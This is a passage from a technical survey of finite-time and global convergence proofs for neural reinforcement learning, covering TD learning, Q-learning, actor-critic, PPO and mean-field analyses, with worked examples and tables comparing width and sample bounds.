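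Correlated data introduce a bias because the current weights depend on the states the agent has recently visited. The remedy is to compare the current weights with those from τ steps earlier, which are almost independent of the current sample. With step size η, the weights move by at most about τη over those steps. Xu and Gu assume that the distribution of states approaches its long-run form at a rate ρ^t, and τ is the number of steps after which the remaining difference is smaller than the final step size. For a final step size of 0.001, τ is 66 if ρ = 0.9 and 688 if ρ = 0.99. Because τ enters the bound as a factor, a slowly mixing environment needs more data, but the rate in T is the same as with independent data, up to logarithms.

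In *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization*, Gaur, Aggarwal and Agarwal (2022) object that Xu and Gu's bound contains a linearisation term that grows as √(log T), where T is the number of steps. They conclude that the result does not give a sample complexity, because no number of steps guarantees a small error for a given network. This is correct if the width is fixed, but the term shrinks as the network widens, and √(log T) grows by only 41% between a thousand and a million steps. If the term falls as m^(−1/6) with the width m, the rate implied by the width that later comparisons attribute to Xu and Gu, a network eight times as wide offsets this growth. Gaur and colleagues avoid linearisation by rewriting the training of a two-layer network as a convex problem, but their algorithm has to solve a complete regression problem in every round.

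Partial observation causes a further mismatch, because the data and the Bellman target come from different processes. In *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that never sees the full state and relies on its last ℓ actions and observations. They treat each such window as a state of a simplified Markov decision process and train a deep ReLU critic by TD with a projection. The real trajectory does not follow the simplified process's transition probabilities. They prove a finite-time error bound that separates the resulting mismatch from sampling error and network error.

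They assume that two histories with the same recent window of ℓ steps lead to beliefs about the hidden state that differ by at most (1−ρ)^ℓ (this ρ is unrelated to the mixing rate above). The optimal values of the real and simplified problems then differ by at most 2r̄(1−ρ)^ℓ/(1−γ)², where r̄ is the largest reward. For r̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a window of 11 steps brings this gap below 0.1. With two actions and two observations, there are about 4 million such windows. If ρ is 0.1, the window has to be 73 steps long.

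### Small and large balls

A small projection ball keeps the network almost linear but may exclude the true value function, while a large one contains better approximations but requires more width. The leading width term in Cai and colleagues' bound is B^(5/2)m^(−1/4), so doubling the radius B requires 1,024 times as many units for the same error. Under Cayci and colleagues' max-norm theorem, doubling both R and ν multiplies the required width by at most 16, apart from a logarithmic correction.

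Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky (2023), in *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, compare the trained network with the best network in the ball, whereas Cai and colleagues compared it with the best linear model. Their theorem holds for a finite set of states, any number of layers, and both independent and correlated samples. It requires smooth activation functions and so excludes ReLU. The gradient of a smooth network changes by at most about 1/√m per unit of distance in weight space, and the proof uses this bound instead of counting switched units.

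They also measure the error differently. If e is the difference between two value functions, the earlier proof used only a lower bound of (1−γ)E[e²] on the progress of an expected TD step. Tian and colleagues use the exact expression,

N(e) = (1−γ) E[e(s)²] + (γ/2) E[(e(s′) − e(s))²].

In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9, N is 0.1 if the estimate for the coin-tossing policy has an error of +1 in both states. If the error is +1 in L and −1 in R, the mean squared error is the same but N is 1. TD therefore makes ten times as much progress on errors of opposite sign as on an equal error in both states.

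Let a be the largest error, at any state, of the best network in the ball. Tian and colleagues prove that the average of N over T steps is at most of order 1/√T + a + 1/√m, up to logarithms. Because N is a squared error and a is not, the bound guarantees a root mean square error of order 0.1 at best when the best network is accurate to 0.01 everywhere. Cai and colleagues' bound contains the square of the approximation error, so a good approximation helps more.

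Tian and colleagues contrast their fixed radius with earlier proofs in which the radius shrinks as 1/√m. Much of this difference is a matter of notation. Cayci and colleagues let each unit move by up to R/√m, which allows the m units a combined distance of R. Xu and Gu start with weights of size 1/√m and multiply the output by √m, so a movement of 1/√m in their network has the same effect as a movement of 1 in a network with weights of ordinary size. Both limits let the predictions change by an amount of order 1, as does the fixed radius B of Cai and colleagues.

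Tian and colleagues evaluated trained policies on three standard control tasks, Mountain Car, CartPole and Acrobot, over 2,000 to 5,000 training steps. Networks confined to a ball of constant radius reached a clearly lower Bellman error than networks whose overall radius shrank as 1/√m. But with the usual scaling, a ball that shrinks this fast barely lets the network move away from its initial function. The result confirms that the ball must not be too small, but the earlier theorems use larger balls than this.

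Tian and colleagues expect their theorem to be most useful at widths around 100, where the network is linear enough to converge but can still adapt to the problem. They also conjecture that TD converges without projection if it starts within a distance of order √m of weights that represent the true values exactly, and report a proof for one hidden layer.

### A faster rate

With linear estimates and suitable features, the squared error of TD falls as 1/T. Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024), in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, proved this rate, up to logarithms, for smooth networks of any depth trained on correlated data. In the original proof, each step reduces the distance between the weights and a fixed solution W* by an amount that depends on the prediction error. This does not make the distance shrink by a constant factor, because many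 weights give the same predictions. For example, if a model predicts w₁ + w₂ and the correct value is 2, the weights (2,0) have no prediction error but are √2 away from the solution (1,1).

Ke and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest solution instead. Let Σ be the average of ∇Q̂(x)∇Q̂(x)ᵀ at initialisation. Directions in which Σ is zero do not affect the linear model's predictions on the data, and the nearest solution agrees with the current weights in those directions. In every other direction, a weight error of squared length d causes a mean squared prediction error of at least λ₀d, where λ₀ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ. Leaving out the width terms, an expected step then satisfies

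d(t+1) ≤ (1 − 2η(1−γ)λ₀) d(t) + Cη².

With η = 1/(2(1−γ)λ₀(t+1)), the first factor is t/(t+1). Multiplying by t+1 and summing over the steps gives a bound on d(T) of order (log T)/((1−γ)²λ₀²T). The bound applies to the final weights, so this is last-iterate convergence, whereas the algorithms of Cai and colleagues and of Cayci and colleagues output averaged weights.

Ke and colleagues assume that λ₀ stays above a positive constant as the network widens. Earlier analyses, including Xu and Gu's, required every eigenvalue of Σ to be positive, which is impossible in a finite problem if the network has more weights than there are state-action pairs. The new assumption is weaker, but the factor 1/λ₀² in the resulting 1/T bound can still be large. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the mean squared length of the gradient, which is at most 1 in Cai and colleagues' network. If the kernel is invertible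 on n state-action pairs, n eigenvalues are non-zero and the smallest of these, λ₀, is at most 1/n, so 1/λ₀² is at least n². Other constants aside, the 1/T bound is smaller than a 1/√T bound only after more than n⁴ steps, or 100 million for 100 pairs.

The width term, of order 1/((1−γ)λ₀√m), has a similar problem. If its constant is 1, a squared error of 0.1 with 100 pairs and γ = 0.9 requires about 100 million units, whereas a table would need 100 entries. If there are infinitely many different inputs, λ₀ normally falls towards zero as the network widens, and the assumption fails.

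The experiments by Ke and colleagues support the assumption only weakly. The researchers trained two-layer networks for 500 passes over 2,000 samples, in one environment with discrete states and one with continuous states divided into a grid. Wider networks converged faster and reached smaller TD errors, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of Σ levelled off as the width grew. In the discrete case they used one-hot inputs, which are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If every state-action pair has its own vector, the inputs are at right angles, and training on one pair doesn't change the predictions for the others. The network then behaves like a table, and the ratio settles at the highest visiting frequency divided by the lowest.

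The general network formula given by Tian and colleagues and by Ke and colleagues has one more factor of 1/√m than the two-layer network in these experiments. Taken literally, this means that moving the parameters within a ball of fixed radius would change the predictions by only about 1/√m, and λ₀ would fall to zero as the width m grows. Their bounds are informative for wide networks only with the usual scaling.

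The same idea works for linear TD. In *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025) proved the first mean-square convergence rates for features that may be linearly dependent, with correlated data and no projection. The expected squared distance to the set of solutions falls as (log t)/t with suitable step sizes. When there are finitely many states, a wide network's linear model usually has dependent features, so the theorem applies to that model. It does not cover the error from replacing the network with the model.

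### The bounds compared

In the table, ε is the target mean squared error, excluding the error in the "remaining" column. Cayci and colleagues bound the unsquared error, so the table shows their bounds converted to squared error. The table omits logarithms and all constants, including those that depend on γ, the radius and λ₀.

| Proof and algorithm | Sampling | Hidden layers | Width | Samples | Remaining error | Projection |
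|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, TD | Independent; trajectory in an appendix | One; more in an appendix | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | Distance from Q^π to the linear class | All weights together |
| Xu and Gu, Q-learning | Trajectory | Any number | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε² | Distance from the optimal Q-function to the linear class | Each layer |
| Cayci and colleagues, TD with early stopping | Independent | One | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ | None if V has the assumed form | None |
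| Cayci and colleagues, max-norm TD | Independent | One | 1/ε | 1/ε² | None if also R > ν | Each unit |
| Tian and colleagues, TD | Independent or trajectory | Any number | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Of order a, the error of the best network in the ball | All weights together |
| Ke and colleagues, TD | Trajectory | Any number | 1/ε² | 1/ε | Distance from Q^π to the linear class | All weights together |

Ke and colleagues leave out of their comparison the max-norm result, whose required width grows most slowly as the target error shrinks. They include an adaptive form of TD by Sun, Li and Wang (2022) that needs between 1/ε and 1/ε² samples, depending on how sparse the semigradients are and how quickly they decay. Only the early-stopping theorem works without the projection, and it requires independent samples. The Q-learning results, including an extension by Ke and colleagues, still need an extra condition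 on the exploration policy, like the one that Cai and colleagues called strong.

### Changing batches, frozen targets and continuous time

Deep Q-learning in practice differs from the algorithms in the table because the agent stores past transitions, trains on small batches of them, and computes its targets from an older copy of the network, which it replaces from time to time. In November 2026, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* gave an exact formula for this process in an infinitely wide network. The formula assumes very small steps and an environment without randomness.

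Suppose that training on a batch X starts at time t₀ with predictions Q₀ and frozen targets y. With K as the neural tangent kernel, the prediction at any input x is

Q_t(x) = Q₀(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−(t−t₀)K(X,X))) (Q₀(X) − y).

The exponential tends to zero, so the predictions on the batch approach the targets. The factor K(x,X) extends the change to other inputs. When the batch changes, the final predictions become the new Q₀. Suppose one input has target 1 and another, at 60 degrees to it, has target 0, and both predictions start at zero. For the two-layer kernel of the previous section, fitting the first input exactly raises the second prediction to 1/3. Fitting the second input then lowers the first prediction to 8/9. With fixed targets, each further round divides the remaining error by 9. After finitely many rounds, the learned function depends on the order of the batches.

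The formula does not show that learning converges once the targets change. In the earlier example with values w and 2w, if the agent fits the first state perfectly to a frozen target and then updates the target, each cycle replaces w with 2γw. At γ = 0.9 this is 1.8w, so the estimate still diverges. In an experiment on DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and then quickly fell to nearly zero. This shows that the predictions fitted the frozen targets, but not that they reached the optimal Q-function. Li and colleagues also analyse frozen targets, but for finite networks with moving features.

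In a second DoorKey experiment, on exploration, an optimisation program used the formula to search for state-action pairs with extreme predicted values and added them to the stored data. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, this raised the average score of standard deep Q-learning from 0 to 0.10, and that of a version with a softmax policy from 0.74 (standard deviation 0.24) to 1.02 (standard deviation 0.22).

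Most of these theorems assume a fixed policy, so the distribution of the data is fixed too. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) studies how that distribution changes when an actor and a critic learn together in an environment with continuous time, states and actions. Both networks are linearised and have one hidden layer of width m. The state moves under random noise, and the agent updates its weights after each episode. For one-dimensional states and actions, Tiwari and colleagues derive a closed system of five quantities that describes the effect of one update: the state, the action, the action's derivative with respect to the state, the value estimate and its time derivative.

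The equations for the action and value describe their probability distributions to within an error of order 1/√m. The learning rate is also of order 1/√m, so the effect of one update may be no larger than the permitted error, and the theorem does not bound the error accumulated over many updates. Tiwari and colleagues leave convergence to future work. In a simple control problem where the agent must steer the state to the origin, simulations of the equations closely matched training in one dimension. On average over 20 random seeds, the actor-critic algorithm itself learned nearly optimal policies in 1, 2, 8 and 32 dimensions.

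## Proofs that policy optimisation reaches the best policy

The theorems above are about estimating the values of a fixed policy, or the optimal values under a strong condition on exploration. An actor-critic method keeps changing its policy, and every change alters the values the critic has to learn and the states the agent visits. The expected reward is also not a concave function of the policy, so gradient steps could stop at a poor policy. Most proofs of global convergence address this by tracking the distance between the current policy and the optimal one, much as the proof for TD tracks the distance to a fixed solution.

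### Policy improvement with exact values

Let ν_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and write ν* for the optimal policy π*. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, compares the two policies:

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E_{s∼ν*}[ Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^π(s,a) ].

In the two-state problem, the best policy starting from L spends 10% of its discounted time in L and 90% in R. Measured by the coin-tossing policy's Q-values, the best policy's choices are better than a coin toss by 0.225 in L and by 0.725 in R. The average of these gains, weighted by discounted time, is 0.675. Dividing by 1−γ gives 6.75, which equals the difference between the two policies' values from L, 9 and 2.25.

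The Q-values in the lemma belong to the current policy, so a critic can learn them by TD, but the states are those that the optimal policy visits. Since no policy beats π*, the right-hand side is never negative. So for any current policy, actions drawn from π* have Q-values at least as high, on average over ν*, as actions drawn from the current policy. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, call this one-point monotonicity, the property that Cai and colleagues had used for TD.

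The update that exploits it is mirror descent:

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(η Q^{π_k}(s,a)).

In each state, the update chooses the policy that maximises the expected Q-value minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current policy, where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). If the current policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 and η = 1, one update raises the probability of switching in L to 0.61 and the probability of staying in R to 0.81.

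If the Q-values lie between 0 and Q_max, one update reduces KL(π*‖π_k) in each state by at least

η Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π_k(a|s)) Q^{π_k}(s,a) − η²Q_max²/8.

Averaged over ν*, the sum equals (1−γ)(J(π*) − J(π_k)). Adding up K updates cancels the intermediate divergences, and the initial one is at most log|A| if the first policy chooses among the |A| actions uniformly. Therefore

(1/K) Σ_k (J(π*) − J(π_k)) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · ( log|A|/(ηK) + ηQ_max²/8 ).

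With η proportional to 1/√K, the average gap falls as 1/√K. For the two-state problem, the best η gives 59/√K, so reaching an average gap of 1 takes about 3,500 updates. The number of states does not appear in the bound.

If the critic supplies Q̂_k instead of Q^{π_k}, the right-hand side gains the average over the iterations of

(1/(1−γ)) · E_{s∼ν*}[ Σ_a (π*(a|s) − π_k(a|s)) (Q^{π_k}(s,a) − Q̂_k(s,a)) ].

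This term does not grow with K, but further updates do not reduce it. If the critic is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere and γ is 0.9, the term is at most 0.2. But TD controls the mean squared error on the agent's own data, not the largest error or the error in the states that π* visits.

### The natural gradient and compatible networks

The neural version of this argument by Wang and colleagues uses the policy

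π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp(τ f(s,a;θ)),

where f is the same two-layer ReLU network as in the TD proof and τ is a number that grows during training. The critic is a second network of the same form, with weights ω. Both networks start from the same random weights, and both stay in a ball of radius R around them.

The shared start matters because it lets the actor use the critic's weights as an approximate natural gradient direction. Let φ_θ(s,a) be the gradient of f with respect to its weights. The natural gradient direction is the weight vector w for which φ_θ·w best fits the Q-values in the least-squares sense, apart from a constant in each state that does not affect the policy. If the critic has the form φ_θ·ω, with the same features, the best fit is w = ω, so the actor can add the critic's weights to its own. Such an actor and critic are called compatible, a notion that Sutton and colleagues introduced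 in 2000. Two networks with separate random starts would have different features, but if they share a start and are wide enough, both nearly keep their initial features and so remain approximately compatible.

Apart from estimation errors, one update is then

τ_{i+1}θ_{i+1} = τ_iθ_i + ηω_i, with τ_{i+1} = τ_i + η.

The actor's weights are thus a running average of the critics' weights and cannot leave the ball, so only τ grows. τ starts at 0, which makes the first policy uniform, and with η = 1/√T it reaches √T after T updates. This growth lets a network whose output hardly changes represent a nearly deterministic policy.

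Wang and colleagues rescale values by 1−γ, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give values between 0 and 1. On this scale, they prove that the best of the T policies has an expected gap of at most

(log|A| + 9R² + M²)/((1−γ)√T)

plus three errors, where M² bounds the expected largest squared output of the initial network. One error comes from estimating the gradient on a finite batch. Another is the critic's error, of order R^(5/4)m^(−1/8), which is the square root of the m^(−1/4) term in the TD theorem. The remaining error comes from imperfect compatibility. It starts as a linearisation error of order R^(3/2)m^(−1/4), but τ multiplies it by up to √T, and dividing by the step size multiplies it by √T again. Keeping the product below 1/√T requires m to grow as R⁶T⁶. Wang and colleagues state a width of order R¹⁰T⁶, which keeps the critic's error below 1/√T as well.

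The theorem also requires batches of order T² and a number of TD steps per update that grows with m. For a gap of ε, T is of order ε⁻², the width is of order ε⁻¹², and the total number of samples is of order ε⁻¹⁴. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R close to 1, the bound is at least 97/√T even without the three errors, so it falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only after about 9,400 updates. At that point T⁶, the order of the width, is about 7 × 10²³.

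### The plain gradient

The ordinary policy gradient moves θ directly, with τ fixed at 1, and returns it to the ball after each step. The theorem for this method concerns ρ, the movement produced by one exact projected gradient step divided by the step size. It is zero exactly at a stationary point. The smallest expected value of ‖ρ‖² over T updates is at most

(8/√T) · E[J(π_{T+1}) − J(π_1)] + 8σ²/B + O(R^(5/2)m^(−1/4)√T + R^(9/4)m^(−1/8)√T),

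where B is the batch size and σ² describes the noise in the gradient. The last term falls to 1/√T only if m grows as T⁸R¹⁸. The table leaves out the unknown constant in front of this width.

| Updates T | T⁸R¹⁸ at R = 1 | T⁸R¹⁸ at R = 2 | Largest possible value of the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.25 |

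With ten inputs, a layer of 10¹⁶ units would have 10¹⁷ weights, which take up 400 petabytes at four bytes each. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gradient has length at most 1/2, so ‖ρ‖² is at most 0.25 whatever the width, and at T = 100 the theorem's bound may be no lower than this even with 10¹⁶ units. The theorem shows that the gradient tends to zero as T and m grow together, but it does not help in choosing the size of a real network.

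A separate theorem bounds how far a stationary policy π can be from the optimum. Its gap is at most 2Q_max/(1−γ) times the distance between the function

u(s,a) = φ_θ(s,a)·θ + (ν*(s)/ν_π(s)) · (π*(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1)

and the nearest function φ_θ·θ′ with θ′ in the ball. The second term of u describes the change in action preferences that would move π towards π*, weighted by how much more often π* visits each state. If the network can make this change, π can be stationary only if the change brings no improvement. When every iterate satisfies this condition, plain policy gradient reaches the optimum at a rate of T^(−1/4). The condition involves the unknown optimal policy, however, and fails for the stationary policy of the first section that stays in L forever. That policy never visits R, so the ratio there is infinite.

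The difference between the plain and natural gradients does not depend on neural critics. *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Xu, Wang and Liang, 2020) proves that, with data from trajectories, plain actor-critic converges to a stationary point and natural actor-critic converges to a global optimum.

### PPO and TRPO

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Liu and colleagues study a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that penalises this divergence. The theorem does not cover most implementations of PPO, which instead clip the ratio of new to old action probabilities. Liu and colleagues also swap the two arguments of the KL divergence, so that the ideal update is exactly the mirror descent step above.

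Each of the K iterations first trains a critic by TD. Stochastic gradient descent then fits the actor's network to the ideal update. With the step sizes in the theorem, the target for the new network f_{k+1} is

(k f_k + Q̂_k)/(k+1),

the average of all critics so far. The policy is proportional to exp((k+1)f_{k+1}/(β√K)), where β is a constant. Apart from errors, this is the same sequence of policies as in neural natural policy gradient. The difference is that Wang and colleagues take a single natural gradient step where Liu and colleagues solve a regression problem. The best of the K policies again comes within order 1/√K of the optimum.

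An error in f_{k+1} matters k+1 times as much as an error of the same size in the latest critic, because the actor's network stores the sum of all earlier updates. Liu and colleagues therefore require a width of order K⁶ for the actor and K² for the critic, with K³ training steps per iteration. At K = 100, these are 10¹², 10⁴ and 10⁶, ignoring constants. The two networks share their initial weights, so in practice the critic must be as wide as the actor.

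These requirements look too low. The bound on the policy gap depends on the size of the error in f, but the derivation uses the mean squared error without taking its square root. An error of 0.01 everywhere has a mean square of 0.0001, so the derivation greatly understates small errors. With the square root, the same argument needs an actor width of order K¹² and K⁶ training steps per iteration. The 1/√K rate in the number of iterations does not change.

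### The mismatch between the data and the optimal policy

The critic learns on the states that the current policy visits, while the performance difference lemma averages over those that π* visits. The proofs connect the two with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If e is the critic's error, then

E_{s∼ν*}[|e(s)|] ≤ C · E_{s∼ν_π}[e(s)²]^(1/2), where C = E_{s∼ν_π}[(ν*(s)/ν_π(s))²]^(1/2).

C is 1 if the two distributions are equal, and infinite if the current policy never visits a state that π* visits. Wang and colleagues assume that a single constant bounds C and three similar coefficients at every iteration. This assumption is standard, but it amounts to assuming that the agent explores well.

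In a simple chain, one action moves the agent forward and the other leads to a dead end without reward. After n forward moves, the agent reaches a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The best policy always moves forward and has a value of 82 when γ = 0.99 and n = 20. The table shows C for the uniform policy, where natural policy gradient starts.

| Moves to the goal | Chance that the uniform policy gets there | C, starting at the first state | C, starting at a random state of the chain |
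|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 31 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 931 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 1 in about 10¹⁵ | 26 million | 4.3 |

The assumption holds for every finite chain, but from the first state, C grows roughly as (2γ)^(n/2), which is exponential in the chain's length. The critic's error in Wang and colleagues' bound falls only as m^(−1/8), so offsetting a factor of 931 would take about 6 × 10²³ times as many units.

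A related problem is that the plain gradient can be small even when the policy is bad. In the 20-move chain, the uniform policy earns about a millionth of the optimal reward. If the policy has one parameter per state, the log-odds of moving forward, its gradient on the rescaled values has a length of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Mirror descent with exact Q-values would do better, since it would first learn to move forward next to the goal, where the two actions' Q-values differ most, and then work backwards. But a critic is trained on the agent's own data, which hardly ever includes those states.

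Starting episodes at random points along the chain reduces C from 931 to about 3. Random starts require a simulator or another way to place the agent in states it cannot yet reach by itself.

### Entropy regularisation

A common remedy for poor exploration is to reward the agent for randomness. Çaycı, He and Srikant (2022), in *Finite-time analysis of entropy-regularized neural natural actor-critic algorithm*, add λ times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward at each step. Their critic uses the max-norm TD method of the previous section, of which Çaycı was the lead author. In the actor, the entropy term pulls the weights back towards their starting point:

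θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t u_t − η_t λ(θ_t − θ_0).

Here u_t is the estimated natural gradient direction. The algorithm limits its length to R/√m for each hidden unit, so no unit ever moves further than R/(λ√m) from its start. In a wide network, every action then keeps a probability of at least about exp(−2R/λ)/|A|.

This guarantee removes one part of the mismatch assumption. Wang and colleagues need bounded ratios for states and actions together, whereas Çaycı and colleagues need them only for states. A starting distribution that covers the optimal policy's states is enough to meet this weaker condition. Entropy does not replace such a starting distribution. The uniform policy has the highest possible entropy, but from the first state of the 20-move chain it reaches the goal only once in a million attempts.

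Çaycı and colleagues make two further changes that improve the bounds. First, they start the hidden units in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, so the initial output is exactly zero. This avoids Wang and colleagues' assumption that the Q-function of every policy equals the random initial network plus a limited correction, although true Q-functions do not depend on a random seed. Second, they bound the actor's approximation error at all inputs at once, because its fixed features have to fit a new Q-function under a new distribution after each update. The critic has to fit only one Q-function at a time. The actor therefore needs a width of order ε⁻⁴ and the critic a width of order ε⁻², and the number of samples is of order ε⁻⁵.

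These figures concern the best policy for the regularised reward, which can fall short of the true optimum by up to λ log|A|/(1−γ). For two actions, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.69. A smaller λ reduces the bias but guarantees less exploration. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the lower bound on an action's probability is already about 10⁻⁹. The stated number of actor samples grows with the fourth power of the inverse of this bound, which is a factor of about 10³⁶. The theorem also requires R to be more than twice the largest Q-value.

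For the true reward, Çaycı and colleagues let λ shrink as 1/√T and again assume the stronger mismatch condition. Their stated bounds are an actor width of order ε⁻⁸ and a sample count of order ε⁻⁶. The constant still contains the inverse of the smallest action probability, which grows without limit if the policies approach a deterministic optimum. The stronger condition bounds the relevant ratios, so a tighter proof could probably remove this factor.

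### Deeper networks and the last policy

The theorems for one hidden layer guarantee only that at least one policy produced during training is good. Their proofs bound the average gap from the optimal policy, so a policy drawn at random from the run is also good in expectation, but the final one may not be. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) extends this kind of guarantee to deep networks by bounding the regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over all iterations. Çaycı and colleagues point out that this paper assumes the network can represent every policy that arises during training, which leaves out the approximation error.

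In *Closing the Gap*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for the final policy. Their networks can have any number of layers, the data come from trajectories, and states and actions can be continuous. The actor outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over actions. In iteration k, the critic fits a series of frozen targets on stored transitions, and the actor takes a plain gradient step whose length is always α/k, regardless of the size of the estimated gradient.

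The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that the gap J(π*) − J(π_k) is at most G times the length of the gradient. The k-th step then raises the reward by at least α/(Gk) times the gap, minus a curvature term of order 1/k² and a term proportional to the error in the gradient estimate. If α is larger than G, the gap shrinks as 1/k until the estimation error dominates. The bound applies to the last policy because every step makes progress in proportion to the remaining gap.

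G can be very large. In the 20-move chain with one parameter per state, the gap at the uniform policy is about 470,000 times the length of the gradient. Proofs of gradient dominance for general policies usually also assume that the Fisher matrix, which measures the policy's sensitivity to its parameters, is never close to singular.

The analysis by Gaur and colleagues requires on the order of ε⁻³ samples, up to logarithms. They divide the critic's error into parts caused by the network's limits, finite data and unfinished optimisation. More samples reduce only the part caused by finite data. They also summarise a 2023 analysis by Tian and colleagues of actor-critic learning with deep networks and trajectory data. That analysis requires only ε⁻² samples, but it covers only finite state and action spaces and proves convergence only to a stationary point.

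| Result | Hidden layers | Data | End point | Policy covered | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, natural gradient | One | Independent | Global optimum | Best of the run | ε⁻¹⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues, PPO | One | Independent | Global optimum | Best of the run | ε⁻⁸ as stated; ε⁻¹⁴ with the square root |
| Çaycı and colleagues, regularised reward | One | Independent | Global optimum of that reward | Best of the run | ε⁻⁵ |
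| Çaycı and colleagues, true reward | One | Independent | Global optimum | Best of the run | ε⁻⁶ |
| *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* | Any number | Independent | Global optimum | Average over the run | ε⁻⁶ |
| Tian and colleagues, actor-critic | Any number | Trajectory | Stationary point | Average over the run | ε⁻² |
| Gaur and colleagues | Any number | Trajectory | Global optimum | Last | ε⁻³ |

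The last column omits constants, including the mismatch coefficients, and for the stationary-point result ε refers to the squared gradient. Gaur and colleagues list ε⁻⁴ for the results of both Wang and colleagues and Çaycı and colleagues, but the theorems in those two papers imply the larger figures in the table. *On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2023) does reach ε⁻⁴, by training the critic through a convex reformulation like the one for fitted Q-iteration in the previous section.

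### Updating the actor and critic together

Most of these algorithms train the critic almost to completion before each change of policy, which keeps the two halves of the proof apart. In practice, both networks usually learn at the same time. One way to analyse this is to let the actor learn more and more slowly than the critic. *Global Convergence of the ODE Limit for Online Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2021) replaces the updates with differential equations. If ζ_t is the actor's learning rate and η_t bounds the critic's error, the reward satisfies

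dJ/dt ≥ cζ_t‖∇J‖² − c′ζ_tη_t

for some constants c and c′. When the critic improves fast enough, the total of the last term over all time is finite, so the reward converges and the actor approaches a stationary point. Global convergence requires a further argument from there. *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) proves convergence, with rates for both networks, when they update online. Its learning rates and its schedule for random exploration have to match carefully.

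*Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (Chen, Duan and Zhao, 2025) proves convergence to a global optimum without separating the learning speeds of the actor and critic, but not with neural networks. It studies the linear quadratic regulator, a control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. The actor and critic each take one step per sample, with a constant ratio between their step sizes. If this ratio is small enough, the errors of the actor, the critic and the estimate of the average cost shrink together, and ε⁻² samples suffice. The best earlier bound for an actor-critic method that trains the critic first was ε⁻⁵. The optimal policy in this problem is a linear function of the state, so the actor only has to learn one matrix.

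In *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026) study problems with finitely many states and actions. They multiply the outputs of a two-layer actor and critic of width m by 1/m^β, with β between 1/2 and 1. They prove that as the width and then the training time go to infinity, the critic converges to the true Q-function of the actor's policy, but the actor only to a stationary point of the expected reward. The limit is the same for every β in this range.

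The choice of β does affect networks of finite width. The random part of the output, which comes from initialisation and sampling, is of order m^(1/2−β), and the first deterministic correction is of order m^(β−1). With 10,000 units, the random and deterministic factors are 0.40 and 0.03 at β = 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 0.75, and 0.02 and 0.63 at β = 0.95. The two are equal at β = 3/4, but training in Georgoudios and colleagues' experiments converged fastest near β = 1, the mean-field scaling. They infer that the deterministic corrections decay quickly during training, while the random part persists.

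## Mean-field proofs, in which the features change

In the linearised proofs, a wide network does no better than a kernel method, because its kernel stays close to its initial value whatever the problem. For the two-layer ReLU network, the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs. Suppose an input has 100 coordinates and only the first affects its value. Two inputs of length 1 that share a first coordinate of 0.1 and are otherwise at right angles have the same value, but a TD step at one changes the prediction at the other by only 0.5% as much as it changes the prediction at the first. Mean-field proofs allow the hidden units to turn towards the first coordinate, and a TD step at one input could then change the prediction at the other by far more.

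### From hidden units to a distribution

Let φ(x;θ) be the contribution of a hidden unit with parameters θ, which include its output weight. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, studied the network

Q̂(x) = (α/m) Σ φ(x;θ_i),

where the scale α need not grow with the width m. Setting α = √m gives the lazy scaling again. If ν is the distribution of the units' parameters, the infinitely wide network is

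Q(x;ν) = α ∫ φ(x;θ) ν(dθ).

The gradient of Q̂ with respect to a single unit contains the factor 1/m. Mean-field analyses cancel it with a step size proportional to m, so that units keep moving at the same speed as the network widens. Under TD, a unit with parameters θ has the average velocity

g(θ;ν) = −α E[ (Q(x;ν) − r − γQ(x′;ν)) ∇φ(x;θ) ].

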